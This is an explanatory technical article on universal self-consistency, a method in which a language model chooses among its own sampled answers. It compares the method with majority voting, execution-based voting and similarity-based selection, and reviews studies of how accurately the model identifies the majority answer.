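# Universal self-consistency: asking a language model to choose among its own free-form answers

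## Why voting fails on free-form answers

Universal self-consistency (USC) is a method for choosing one of several answers that a language model has given to the same question. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as an extension of self-consistency, an older technique that chooses an answer by majority vote. Voting requires answers that a program can compare for exact equality, such as numbers or option letters. USC removes this requirement by giving the model all of its answers in one prompt and asking it to name the one most consistent with the rest.

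### Sampling and the vote

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives essentially the same text on every run. Sampling draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, so two runs on the same question can produce different text after a few words.

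A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. If three possible tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, T = 1 leaves them unchanged, while T = 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, which is why people call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

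Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, found a use for this randomness. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), then sampled 40 responses to each question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model. Each response is a candidate. A small parser extracts the final answer from each one, and the most frequent answer wins:

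$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer from candidate $i$ of $n$, and the bracket equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't. The count does not use the reasoning. For arithmetic, the parser takes the first number after the phrase "The answer is", and for commonsense questions it takes the whole string after that phrase. This works because the worked examples in the prompt all end with an answer in this form, and the model mostly copies it.

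In one problem from the paper, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The task is to find how far he rides between the stops. Greedy decoding with PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, gave 40 because the reasoning subtracted only the 20 miles before the first stop. Both sampled responses shown in the paper gave 25. Suppose five samples end in 25, 40, 25, 45 and 25. The answer 25 gets three votes, while 40 and 45 (the mile marker of the second stop) get one each, so self-consistency returns 25, which is correct (60 − 20 − 15 = 25).

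Wang and colleagues supposed that voting works because correct lines of reasoning converge on one answer while mistaken ones lead to different answers. In 2022, voting raised PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Newer models gain much less on problems of this kind. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight open-weight models on 500 competition problems and found that going from one sample to eight added 3.5 points for models without a reasoning mode and 1.1 points for models with one. The gain was smaller mostly because the reasoning models had fewer errors to correct; in both groups, voting removed about a quarter of the errors left by a single sample. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little room to improve,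 going from 98% to 99.6% with 15 samples at about 15 times the cost. However, that study is small and has a single author, and it used another model call rather than a vote count to choose the answer.

Mistakes are also less reliably scattered than they looked. Althoubi switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Reasoning raised the rate in all ten comparisons, including from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model on the competition problems. This matters because a vote selects a wrong answer when enough samples agree on it. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, on hard science questions, if a model's most likely answer is wrong, drawing more samples only makes the vote more likely to choose it. Every form of consensus has this problem, including USC.

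### Where the count breaks

The voting formula requires a test of whether two answers are equal. Wang and colleagues noted that their method applies only where the final answer comes from a fixed set, but the problem arises even in mathematics. As *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) points out, 1/√3 and √3/3 are the same number, but a program that compares strings treats them as two answers. If five samples end in 1/√3, √3/3, √(1/3), 1/2 and 1/2, the first three agree, but the string count gives each of them one vote and returns 1/2 with two. Those three samples form the majority set, which is the largest group of candidates whose answers have the same meaning.

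In mathematics, the usual way to match answers written differently is a symbolic checker, a program that tests whether two expressions are algebraically equal. But even there, a language model can make the comparison instead. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, used one to grade answers because even 2/3 can be written in several ways. The model agreed with human labels on 95.5% of 200 cases.

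Unlike mathematical expressions, prose answers can't be matched using algebra. A reply to a factual question may be a name, a sentence that contains the name, or a paragraph around it. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) describes a workaround for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. The method finds stretches of text that several replies share and counts how many replies contain each. Wang and colleagues had already used voting on HotpotQA in 2022, with worked examples in the prompt, and raised exact-match accuracy from 28.9% to 33.8%. Whether voting can be used on a task therefore depends partly on how tightly the prompt fixes the form of the answer.

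Lists bring a different difficulty, because two lists can agree in part. Ask for the three largest moons of Jupiter and suppose three candidates come back:

- Ganymede, Callisto, Io
- Ganymede, Callisto, Europa
- Ganymede, Io, Titan

Each list occurs once, so the vote is a three-way tie, even though the lists overlap a good deal. Chen and colleagues show a real example in which the question asks for a list of entities and no two candidates match. The model still picked the list whose entries appeared most often across all the candidates.

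A summary has no separate final answer to extract. In GovReport, one of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used, the source documents run to about 7,900 words and the reference summaries to about 500. Two sampled summaries of that length will almost never be identical. When all the samples differ, each gets one vote and the tie-breaking rule alone determines the winner.

Sometimes the candidates are different answers that are all correct. In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 1, 2, 3 and 4, a player can make 24 as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 or as (1 + 2 + 3) × 4. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) gives this as a reason against majority voting on the game, since counting solutions can fail to account for different ones being equally valid.

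Voting fails most thoroughly on programs. One candidate may sort a list with a loop, another with a built-in function, and a third may differ from one of these only in its variable names. All three behave identically, but comparing their text would put each in its own group.

### Voting on execution results

Unlike a summary, a program can be run and its output compared with that of other programs. Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, sampled programs from Codex, an early OpenAI code model, ran each one on test inputs, and chose the program that matched the most others. Two programs match only if they return the same output on every test input. A program that crashes matches no other program, even one that also crashes. On Spider, a benchmark of questions to translate into database queries, choosing from 25 candidates this way scored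 63.6%, compared with 50.8% for greedy decoding and 48.5% for a single sample.

The method needs only inputs, not correct outputs, and inputs are often much easier to get. It also needs code that runs and a safe place to run it, with limits on time and memory. Shi and colleagues could not readily run Bash commands in isolation, so they measured how much the text of the commands overlapped instead. Agreement on a few inputs also only approximates equivalence, because two functions may both return 0 for an empty list and differ on every other input.

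Counting votes fairly can even require knowledge of the task. *Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages* (2022), which also votes on the results of generated programs, gives four votes to each result that supports a statement about a table and one to each that refutes it, on the reasoning that a small bug in a program tends to bias the result towards "refuted".

Requiring exact agreement on outputs can also be too strict. If two good programs differ on one edge case out of ten inputs, an all-or-nothing comparison puts them in separate groups. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter et al., 2026) instead adds up agreement input by input, so this pair would score nine out of ten. With 64 candidates from a small Qwen3 model on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, this rule scored 41.2%, compared with an average of 30.8% for a single sample. The test inputs came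 from the benchmark itself, so the result is probably somewhat better than it would be if a model had to invent them.

### Consensus without exact match

Choosing an output by partial agreement is one case of a general rule, which is to choose the candidate with the highest total similarity to all the others.

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \sum_{j \neq i} s(y_i, y_j)$$

In *It's MBR All the Way Down*, Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) trace this rule to minimum Bayes risk decoding, an idea from statistics that machine translation researchers had used for years. They show that self-consistency is the special case in which $s$ equals 1 when two extracted answers match and 0 otherwise.

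A softer $s$ breaks the tie among the three lists of moons in favor of the correct one. Let $s$ be the number of moons that two lists share. The correct list, with Ganymede, Callisto and Io, shares two moons with each of the others and scores 4. The other two lists share only Ganymede with each other, so each scores 2 + 1 = 3.

*Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles* (2025) applies the same sum to programs. Some direct evidence also links a central position in the pool to quality. Ontalvilla and colleagues turned whole responses to mathematics problems into numerical vectors and found that the response nearest the centre was right more often than a random one. Choosing the response farthest from the centre lowered accuracy by up to nearly 20 points.

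But someone has to choose $s$, and that choice determines what "agreement" means. A measure based on shared words would treat "profits rose by 5%" and "profits fell by 5%" as nearly identical. Bertsch and colleagues collect cases from translation where flaws in the measure affected which outputs were selected. Selection by BLEU, which scores overlapping word sequences, favors short sentences. COMET, a score from a trained neural network, responds too weakly to differences in names and numbers, and selection by COMET lets more errors in them through.

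Wang and colleagues had already noted that self-consistency could extend to open text, given a good measure of whether two answers agree or contradict each other. Chen and colleagues define no such measure. They leave the comparison to the selector, the model that reads the candidates and chooses one, which in USC is the same model that wrote them. Users therefore don't need a new measure for every task, but the measure becomes implicit, so nobody can write it down or check that the model applies it the same way each time.

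### What a selector has to beat, and what to ask of it

Three comparison points tell whether a selector earns its cost.

- The greedy answer is the single answer at temperature 0, which is what a user would get without any of this machinery.
- A random pick is one candidate drawn at random from the pool. Its expected score is that of a single sampled answer.
- The oracle is a hypothetical selector that always takes the best candidate in the pool, so no selection method can beat it on that pool.

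Greedy decoding can be much more accurate than picking a sampled answer at random. On the MATH benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured 33.2% accuracy for gpt-3.5-turbo with greedy decoding and 26.3% with a random pick from answers sampled at temperature 1.0. A selector that improved on the random pick by five points would still be less accurate than greedy decoding. Papers that report only the gain over a random pick can therefore make a method look more useful than it is.

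In Launer and colleagues' LiveCodeBench experiment, at least one of the 64 candidates was fully correct on 48.9% of problems, so their rule closed a bit more than half the gap between a single sample and this oracle score. On a multiple-choice question, however, a large enough pool will usually contain the right letter by luck, and the oracle score is then a poor measure of what the model can do.

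The criterion given to the selector also matters. USC proper asks for the most consistent candidate, meaning the one most typical of the pool. Where answers are countable, anyone can check that choice against a tally. A selector asked for the best candidate must instead judge the quality of the answers themselves. Prompted self-selection is the wider term for any procedure that asks a model in words to choose among its own candidates, whatever the criterion.

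Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, sampled 16 responses to each of 150 competition-mathematics questions from each of three open reasoning models. The majority answer was correct in 78.4% of cases, and at least one response was correct in 87.7%. Perfect selection for quality rather than typicality could therefore raise accuracy from 78.4% to 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, a correct answer was present only 43% of the time, so no selector could have corrected the remaining 57% of the vote's errors.

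A selector can gain any of those nine points only by departing from the majority, which can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. If it corrects R answers and makes D right answers wrong over N questions, accuracy changes by (R − D)/N. Asking for the best answer improves accuracy only if the model's judgement is good enough to keep R above D. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the most consistent response need not be the best one, but they chose consistency because they expected agreement to be easier for a model to judge than correctness.

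## How the selection prompt works

USC samples candidate answers as usual, then makes one more model call to choose among them, so eight candidates require nine calls. Chen and colleagues' selection prompt begins "I have generated the following responses to the question", followed by the question and the candidates, labelled Response 0, Response 1 and so on. After the last candidate, the prompt instructs the model to evaluate the responses and pick the most consistent one "based on majority consensus". The final line requires the reply to start with "The most consistent response is Response X", where X is a number.

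### From samples to a returned answer

For a question x and n candidates, the procedure is:

1. Sample n candidates for x at a temperature above 0.
2. Put x into a new prompt, followed by all the candidates, numbered from 0 to n − 1.
3. Add the selection instruction and the required form of the reply.
4. Send the prompt to the same model and read the number k from its reply.
5. If k is a whole number from 0 to n − 1, return candidate k exactly as the model first wrote it. Otherwise send the prompt again, up to a fixed number of times, and then return a fallback chosen in advance.

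The model makes its selection in a separate call, so its context doesn't show that it wrote the candidates, and the "I" in the prompt's opening line presents them as the user's. The model chooses a candidate rather than writing a new answer. The program then copies that candidate unchanged from its stored list, including any typos.

A working program has to add the fallback in step 5 to the published method. A reply may contain two choices, a statement that no answers agree, or a number that isn't on the list. The code in *Use LLMs to Combine Different Responses*, a documentation page for Instructor, a Python library that makes models return data in a fixed structure, gets this check wrong. It requests a single integer and rejects any number greater than the number of responses. With three candidates numbered 0, 1 and 2, the number 3 passes this check, and the program then fails when it looks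 for a fourth item. A reply of −1 also passes, and because Python treats −1 as the last position in a list, the user gets the last candidate with no error message. The correct test is 0 ≤ k < n, where k is the number in the reply and n is the number of candidates.

Mismatched numbering can cause a similar silent error. Learn Prompting's tutorial *Universal Self-Consistency* numbers candidates from 1 instead of 0. Either works, but a program that labels candidates from 1 and looks them up from 0 will return the candidate after the chosen one.

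The choice of fallback also affects an experiment's results. The easiest fallback is to return the first candidate. Because the candidates are independent samples for the same question, the first has the same expected score as a random pick, so frequent fallbacks pull the measured gain towards zero. They also make Response 0 seem to be chosen more often than it was, which a researcher could mistake for position bias, a systematic preference for candidates in certain positions. An experiment should therefore count its fallbacks separately.

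### Settings of the original study

Chen and colleagues tested USC on an instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM 2-L (one trained to follow requests) and on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Both models date from 2023 and have since been replaced. They sampled eight candidates by default, at temperature 0.6 for PaLM 2-L and 1.0 for gpt-3.5-turbo. USC, voting and the random pick all used the same candidates, so any difference between their scores comes from how they selected an answer.

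| Benchmark | Task | Model | Worked examples when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, MATH | Mathematics problems | Both | None |
| BIRD-SQL | Turning questions into database queries | gpt-3.5-turbo | One |
| ARCADE | Python code for data science notebooks | gpt-3.5-turbo | None |
| GovReport, SummScreen | Summaries of reports and TV transcripts | PaLM 2-L | None |
| TruthfulQA | Open questions that test truthfulness | Both | One |

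The mathematics candidates were generated without worked examples to copy, so they end in many different forms. On the two code benchmarks, USC didn't need to run the programs, but the researchers removed those with syntax errors before the selection.

The paper first appeared in November 2023. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2024) later presented it as a poster, *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Models*, at a workshop on in-context learning at ICML, a machine learning conference.

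### A number that can be counted

In one of the two prompts printed in the paper, the question is how many three-digit numbers of the form "ab5" are divisible by 3, where a and b stand for digits. A number is divisible by 3 when its digits add up to a multiple of 3, so a + b must be 1, 4, 7, 10, 13 or 16. There are 1, 4, 7, 9, 6 and 3 ways to make these sums (a can't be 0), which gives 30 numbers.

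The paper prints three candidates, followed by an ellipsis. Responses 0 and 2 both reach 30. Response 1 wrongly requires a + b itself to be a multiple of 3, then counts some impossible digits, such as 11, and reaches 32. The majority answer among these three is 30, so the selector would be right to choose either Response 0 or Response 2.

A person can see this at once, but a simple parser can't. A parser that searches for "the answer is" finds the phrase only in Response 1 and returns 32. One that takes the last number in each response produces a three-way tie: 32 from Response 1, 30 from Response 2, and 3 from Response 0, which ends with a general remark about divisibility by 3. Someone could write a parser that handles all three responses, but only after seeing how they end.

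Instructor runs the same question with gpt-4o and three candidates. Two answer "30" and one gives a full sentence containing 30, so all three belong to the majority even though the strings differ. The selector chose Response 0, which gives the right number, but its reasoning stops after stating the condition that a and b must satisfy. None of the three candidates shows the count that leads to 30.

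### Lists that only overlap

The other printed prompt is for a question from TruthfulQA about where people drink less coffee than they do in Mexico. Again the paper shows three candidates before an ellipsis:

- Response 0 names Japan, China and the United Kingdom.
- Response 1 names Japan, China and India.
- Response 2 names Japan, China, Saudi Arabia and India.

No two lists match, so an exact vote is tied, as it was for the lists of moons. Japan and China appear in all three lists, India in two, and the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia in one each.

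The similarity sum used to choose the answer in the moons example counts the entries each response shares with the others. Response 0 shares two countries with each of the other lists, so it scores 4. Responses 1 and 2 share three countries with each other and two with Response 0, so they tie at 5, which rules out Response 0.

Jaccard similarity can break the tie by accounting for the lengths of the lists. It divides the number of shared entries by the number of distinct entries in the two lists combined. Responses 1 and 2 share three of four countries (0.75), Responses 0 and 1 share two of four (0.5), and Responses 0 and 2 share two of five (0.4). Response 1 now wins because Saudi Arabia makes Response 2 less similar to the others. Another reasonable rule gives each list one point for every time one of its countries appears anywhere in the pool, and this rule picks Response 2.

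| Rule | Response 0 | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of shared entries | 4 | **5** | **5** |
| Sum of Jaccard similarities | 0.90 | **1.25** | 1.15 |
| Total appearances of its entries | 7 | 8 | **9** |
| Average appearances per entry | 2.33 | **2.67** | 2.25 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the score is divided by the length of the list. The total gives Response 2 credit for a fourth entry that no other candidate supports.

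*LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, 2024), a set of lecture slides by Zhou, who co-wrote the USC paper, gives the model's choice as "Response 2". The slides number the candidates from 1 and the paper numbers them from 0, so this is the paper's Response 1, which lists Japan, China and India. The choice agrees with both the Jaccard sum and the average. But a single choice can fit many rules, and any candidates omitted at the ellipsis would change the counts. The example shows that the model chose sensibly, but not which rule it followed or whether it would follow the same rule on another list.

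### What "consistent" means

Chen and colleagues let the model decide what counts as similar, so the meaning of "consistent" can change with the task. It can mean equal numbers in mathematics and overlapping entries in lists. For summaries it presumably means shared content, and for code it might mean similar logic or the same behavior.

"Consistent" can also mean that a response doesn't contradict itself, regardless of the other candidates. Learn Prompting at one point describes USC as choosing the most "internally consistent" answer, and elsewhere as choosing the most accurate or reasonable one. Instructor describes it as judging the quality of individual responses. If people who explain the method interpret the instruction so differently, a model's interpretation may well vary too. The phrase about majority consensus points to agreement among the candidates, but the instruction to "evaluate"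 them sounds like a request to judge quality.

Oh and Lee (2025) note in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* that USC sometimes chooses a more accurate response that disagrees with the majority, which they attribute to the model's own reasoning. A user may welcome the better answer, but the choice then reflects the model's own view of the question and no longer measures agreement among the responses.

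Their own method replaces the instruction with a formula. After each response, the program adds six special tokens and averages the model's internal representations of them to get one vector per response. It then calculates the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ between each pair of vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The score of response $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \exp(S_{ij}/0.5)$$

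and the highest score wins. The exponential gives extra weight to close matches. Suppose three of five candidates agree and have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. A fourth has a different answer and a similarity of 0 to all three. The fifth tries to cover both answers, with a similarity of 0.6 to each of the three and 0.75 to the fourth. A plain average would choose this compromise, at 0.64 against 0.60 for each of the agreeing candidates. The formula gives the compromise 3.6 and the agreeing candidates 4.1, so it selects one of the three.

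Anyone can check this calculation, and its result doesn't depend on the order of the candidates, but it doesn't fully define agreement. Oh and Lee trained the special tokens to bring together responses with the same final answer, so what counts as "similar" for summaries or programs depends on how well that training carries over to them. The method also needs access to the model's internals, while USC needs only a text prompt and so works with models offered through an online service.

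### Which member of the majority to return

USC returns a whole text, so it matters which member of the majority set it picks, because texts with the same conclusion can differ a lot in quality. In a vote on numbers, the program can return any member of the majority set, because the user only wants the number.

Learn Prompting gives an example in which five candidates all name Jupiter as the largest planet. The model chose Response 4, which adds that more than 1,300 Earths would fit inside Jupiter. Any of the five would have satisfied the instruction, including Response 2, which gives Jupiter's diameter and wrongly claims that this makes it over twice as large as any other planet. Saturn's diameter is more than four fifths of Jupiter's. Selecting for agreement did not filter out this error because all five candidates reached the same conclusion, and the prompt has no rule for preferring a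 candidate without the error.

The instruction to follow the majority also has no correct result when different answers tie, such as when four candidates answer 30 and four answer 32. The voting program that Chen and colleagues used for comparison always picked the lowest-numbered of the tied candidates. USC could pick a different one, and they report that the format of the responses influenced its choice. Neither way of breaking ties has much to do with correctness, but the voting program's rule is known in advance. When answers tie, a disagreement between USC and the vote is therefore not evidence that the model failed to find the majority.

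A developer could add a tie-breaking rule to the prompt, such as choosing the shortest candidate in the largest group. The model would have to identify the groups correctly before applying the rule.

### Naming the index before or after reasoning

When the reply has to start with the chosen index, the model chooses a candidate before writing any comparison, so an explanation after the index can't change the choice. But the reply is short, and a program can find the number in the first line.

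*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) changes one phrase of the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. It replaces "Start your answer with" with "Format your answer as", which lets the model reason before it names a candidate.

One example is a word problem about Elise, who writes out the alphabet twice, then half of it, and then writes all of that again. The correct total is 130 letters, but one candidate adds 52 and 65 in the last step and gets 117. The selector noted that Responses 0 and 1 agreed on 130 and had similar reasoning, and then chose Response 0. On a programming problem, the same model with the same instruction chose Response 0 without writing any comparison first. Kang and colleagues suggest that a definite answer gives the model something to check step by step, while it struggles to explain what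 makes one program more consistent than another.

These two examples show that a model may not reason before choosing, even when the prompt allows it. In this pair, the model wrote no comparison on the task where agreement is harder to see. Two examples are too few to show that reasoning first leads to better choices. A stricter prompt would tell the model to write down each candidate's conclusion, group the ones that match, and only then name the index. This makes the reply longer and more expensive, but it leaves a record that a person can check.

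A structured output format can unintentionally prevent the selector from comparing the answers in writing before it chooses. In Instructor, each candidate has one field for its reasoning and another for its answer, but the selector's reply has only a field for the index. Requiring the index first matters less for models with a reasoning mode, because the requirement applies only to the visible reply, which they start after working through the problem.

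Putting the reasoning first makes the reply harder to parse. In the example about Elise, the reply mentions Responses 0 and 1 before its conclusion. A program that takes the first number after the word "Response" would get the right result here only because the chosen candidate happened to be mentioned first. Searching for the whole closing phrase and taking its last occurrence is safer.

### Why there is no confidence score

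Voting produces an answer and its share of the vote. If all eight candidates agree, the share is 100%. If they split 3, 2, 2 and 1, the winner's share is 37.5%. Zhou writes in his slides that answers with more agreement are more likely to be correct. A program can use the share to decide when to pass a question to a person, though a model that repeats the same mistake will also produce a high share.

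USC returns one index, such as "Response 4", whether the responses all agree or are badly divided. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation. Kang and colleagues add that USC doesn't score the quality of individual responses, so it can't rank the ones it didn't choose. Their alternative scores each response by how concentrated the model's token probabilities were while generating it.

The model's probability for the index it names is a poor confidence score because it doesn't measure how much the candidates agree. If eight candidates all say the same thing, the model might give each index a probability of one eighth, since there is no basis for choosing among them. It might also give one index a probability of 90% when the candidates disagree, because that response is better written.

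Chen and colleagues propose, as future work, having the model group the candidates or compare them in pairs. Grouping would restore a vote share, the size of the largest group divided by n. Pairwise comparison needs 28 judgements for eight candidates, whereas USC needs one selection call. Grouping works well for the "ab5" question but poorly for the coffee lists, where a strict test of equality would put each response in its own group, for a share of one third. Response 1's average Jaccard similarity to the other two lists is 0.63, which better reflects how much the lists have in common.

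Even so, a score of 0.63 can't be read as a 63% chance of being right until someone has compared such scores with actual results on many questions. Scores are calibrated if they match accuracy, for example if about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Oh and Lee report a low calibration error for their method's scores on both short and long answers. USC can't be tested this way because it doesn't produce a score.

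## Whether the model finds the majority answer

On arithmetic problems, a parser can extract the final answer from every response, so researchers can identify the majority answer independently of the selector. They can then measure how often USC selects a response with that answer.

### The original comparison with counted votes

Chen and colleagues checked this with PaLM 2-L on GSM8K and MATH. For each question, they compared USC's choice with the response chosen by counting votes in the same pool, first with 8 candidates and then with 16. They counted a case separately as a tie when the two methods chose different responses that shared the highest number of votes.

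Ties accounted for a notable part of the differences, especially with 8 candidates. Differences caused by ties aren't errors by the selector. Smaller pools tie more often. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, 8 samples split 4–4 about 27% of the time, while 16 samples split 8–8 about 20% of the time.

The model's choice matched the majority vote less often with 16 candidates than with 8, even though ties accounted for a smaller share of the mismatches. The model must therefore have missed real majorities more often. Accuracy on GSM8K also fell at 16 candidates, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have trouble with long prompts or with counting.

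On both benchmarks, the match rate was higher than USC's own accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that a model can judge agreement more easily than correctness. They may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence, because a selector can match the majority without judging anything. On MATH, USC's accuracy was only 37.4%, so the match rate didn't need to be high to exceed it.

For GSM8K, the published accuracies allow a rough estimate of how often a random pick would match the vote. With PaLM 2-L, a random pick was correct 82.9% of the time and the vote was wrong 9.6% of the time. When the vote is wrong, at most half of the candidates can have the correct answer, so the random pick was right and the vote wrong at most 4.8% of the time. Both were therefore right at least 78.1% of the time, and a selector that ignored the candidates' content would match the vote at least that often.

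With 8 candidates, USC scored 90.2% on GSM8K and the vote 90.4%; on MATH they scored 37.4% and 37.9%. These gaps come only from questions on which the two methods gave different answers. On those questions, USC alone was right about as often as the vote alone. Chen and colleagues confirm that USC sometimes chose a correct response when the vote failed.

The selector may have judged the mathematics and recognised a better solution, or the disagreements may have occurred where the candidates were badly divided. If eight candidates split 3, 2, 2 and 1, the leading answer may be only slightly more likely to be right than its rivals, so missing it barely lowers accuracy. Ma and Zhang found some evidence that wrong votes come from divided pools. When a reasoning model's 16-response vote was wrong, they checked eight further responses from the same model, and most often no answer reached five of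 the eight. The selector can therefore miss many majorities and still have nearly the same accuracy as majority voting.

### Majority sets in three open models

Oh and Lee measured detection more directly by comparing how often USC's choice and a random pick fell in the majority set. They tested three open models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters). Each model wrote 10 candidates per question at temperature 0.9, on up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark.

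Four of the benchmarks have short answers: GSM8K, MATH, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects). The prompt told the model to put its final answer in a box, so a program could extract the answers and find the majority set by exact match.

The other three are TruthfulQA, MS MARCO NLG (questions to answer in prose from supplied web passages) and HumanEval (short Python functions). For these, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, received the ten responses and the selector's choice. Its instructions were to group the responses by meaning, count each group and decide whether the choice belonged to the largest, ignoring whether the responses were true.

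| Model | Random pick in majority set | USC in majority set | Part of the gap to 100% that USC closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.9% | 79.1% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 84.4% | 12% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.2% | 90.1% | 28% |

Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest Llama model, chose a majority answer 79.1% of the time, but a random pick would have done so 74.9% of the time, so reading the candidates added only 4.2 points. A random pick lands in the majority set with a probability equal to that set's share of the pool. If the majority sets on three questions contain 10, 8 and 4 of the ten candidates, for example, a random pick would succeed 73% of the time on average, and so would always returning the first candidate. The 74.9% for Llama-3.1-8B means that, on average, about seven and a half of its ten candidates belonged to the majority set.

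The last column, calculated from Oh and Lee's figures, is USC's improvement over the random pick divided by the largest improvement possible, so 0% means no better than chance and 100% means the selector always finds the majority. All three models are much closer to chance. The majorities were not hard to detect, since Oh and Lee's own vector-based method reached 93.0% to 97.3%.

High scores can be especially misleading on easy benchmarks. On GSM8K, Llama-3.3-70B chose an answer in the majority set 98.7% of the time, but a random pick did so 98.3% of the time because nearly all the candidates agreed. On MATH, which is more informative, the same model scored 91.1% against 83.7% for a random pick, closing nearly half of the gap between a random pick and a perfect score.

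USC did worse than the random pick in three of the 21 pairings of model and benchmark: Qwen3-8B on MMLU, Qwen3-8B on MS MARCO, and Llama-3.3-70B on HumanEval. On HumanEval, it solved two fewer problems out of 164, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The long-answer scores depend on how well GPT-4.1 can group and count ten responses, the same ability the study tests in the selectors. These scores are least certain for code, because the referee's prompt is worded for sentences and their conclusions, while the HumanEval candidates are functions with no concluding sentence. Running the functions would have grouped them more reliably. The short-answer scores don't depend on GPT-4.1's grouping and counting, and they are also low. On those four benchmarks, USC closed 16% of the gap for Llama-3.1-8B, 22% for Qwen3-8B and 37% for Llama-3.3-70B.

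### How much of voting's gain USC keeps

A user may care less about missed majorities than about the accuracy lost by missing them. If $A$ stands for accuracy, the share of voting's gain that USC keeps is

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{A_{\text{USC}} - A_{\text{single}}}{A_{\text{vote}} - A_{\text{single}}}$$

The share is 100% when USC is as accurate as voting and 0% when it is no more accurate than a single sampled answer. It can also exceed 100% or be negative.

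| Model | Benchmark | Single sample | USC | Vote | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | GSM8K | 82.9 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 97% |
| PaLM 2-L | MATH | 28.0 | 37.4 | 37.9 | 95% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | GSM8K | 68.5 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 93% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | MATH | 26.3 | 38.1 | 38.0 | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Six short-answer sets | 64.3 | 67.7 | 72.2 | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | Six short-answer sets | 74.0 | 75.4 | 77.1 | 45% |
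| Llama-3.3-70B | Six short-answer sets | 81.4 | 82.5 | 82.7 | 85% |

Chen and colleagues report the accuracies in the first four rows, and Oh and Lee report those in the last three. The shares were calculated for this report, and neither paper gives them. The six short-answer sets are the four described above plus CommonsenseQA and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

The calculation assumes that the single-sample score equals the expected score of a random pick from the pool. Chen and colleagues measured a random pick, but Oh and Lee report a single "vanilla" response, which may not have used the same sampling settings. If that response came from greedy decoding, the baseline is probably too high, which would make the true shares for the open models larger than those in the table. For PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, using the greedy answer as the baseline changes the share only from 97% to 96%.

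The share is also unstable when voting adds little. For Llama-3.3-70B, voting added only 1.3 points, so the share could be anywhere from 77% to 92% just from rounding in the published averages.

With Llama-3.1-8B, USC kept 33% of voting's gain on GSM8K and 41% on MATH, no better than its average over six benchmarks. For this model, then, comparing one or two mathematics benchmarks with that average does not exaggerate the difference between the studies. With Llama-3.3-70B, USC kept 89% of the gain on MATH but none on GSM8K, where a single response scored 95.9%, USC 95.8% and the vote 96.9%. The model's choice there was in the majority set 98.7% of the time, but when almost every pool has a large majority, the few misses can cancel the whole gain.

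A similar calculation is possible for Chen and colleagues' code benchmarks, using a vote on execution results as the reference. On BIRD-SQL, gpt-3.5-turbo's selections achieved 97% of the gain from that vote without running any of the queries. On ARCADE, they achieved 94% of the gain from a vote that compared outputs leniently.

High accuracy doesn't prove that the selector found the majority answer, because it can also choose a correct answer from the minority. On the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, using Llama-3.3-70B, universal self-consistency (USC) chose a truthful answer 50.6% of the time, compared with 48.8% for Oh and Lee's method. But USC chose from the majority set less often, 86.5% of the time compared with 94.1%.

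### What could explain the difference

Model size may affect whether the model finds the majority answer. In Oh and Lee's study, which used the same prompt throughout, the 70-billion-parameter model kept about twice as large a share of the gain as either 8-billion-parameter model and closed more of the gap in finding majorities. Kang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on LiveCodeBench, where USC did worse than greedy decoding with Llama-3.1-8B and better with Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. They suggest that the small model has a limited ability to recognise consistency. But the larger model also comes from a different family and specialises in code, so the difference may not be due to size alone.

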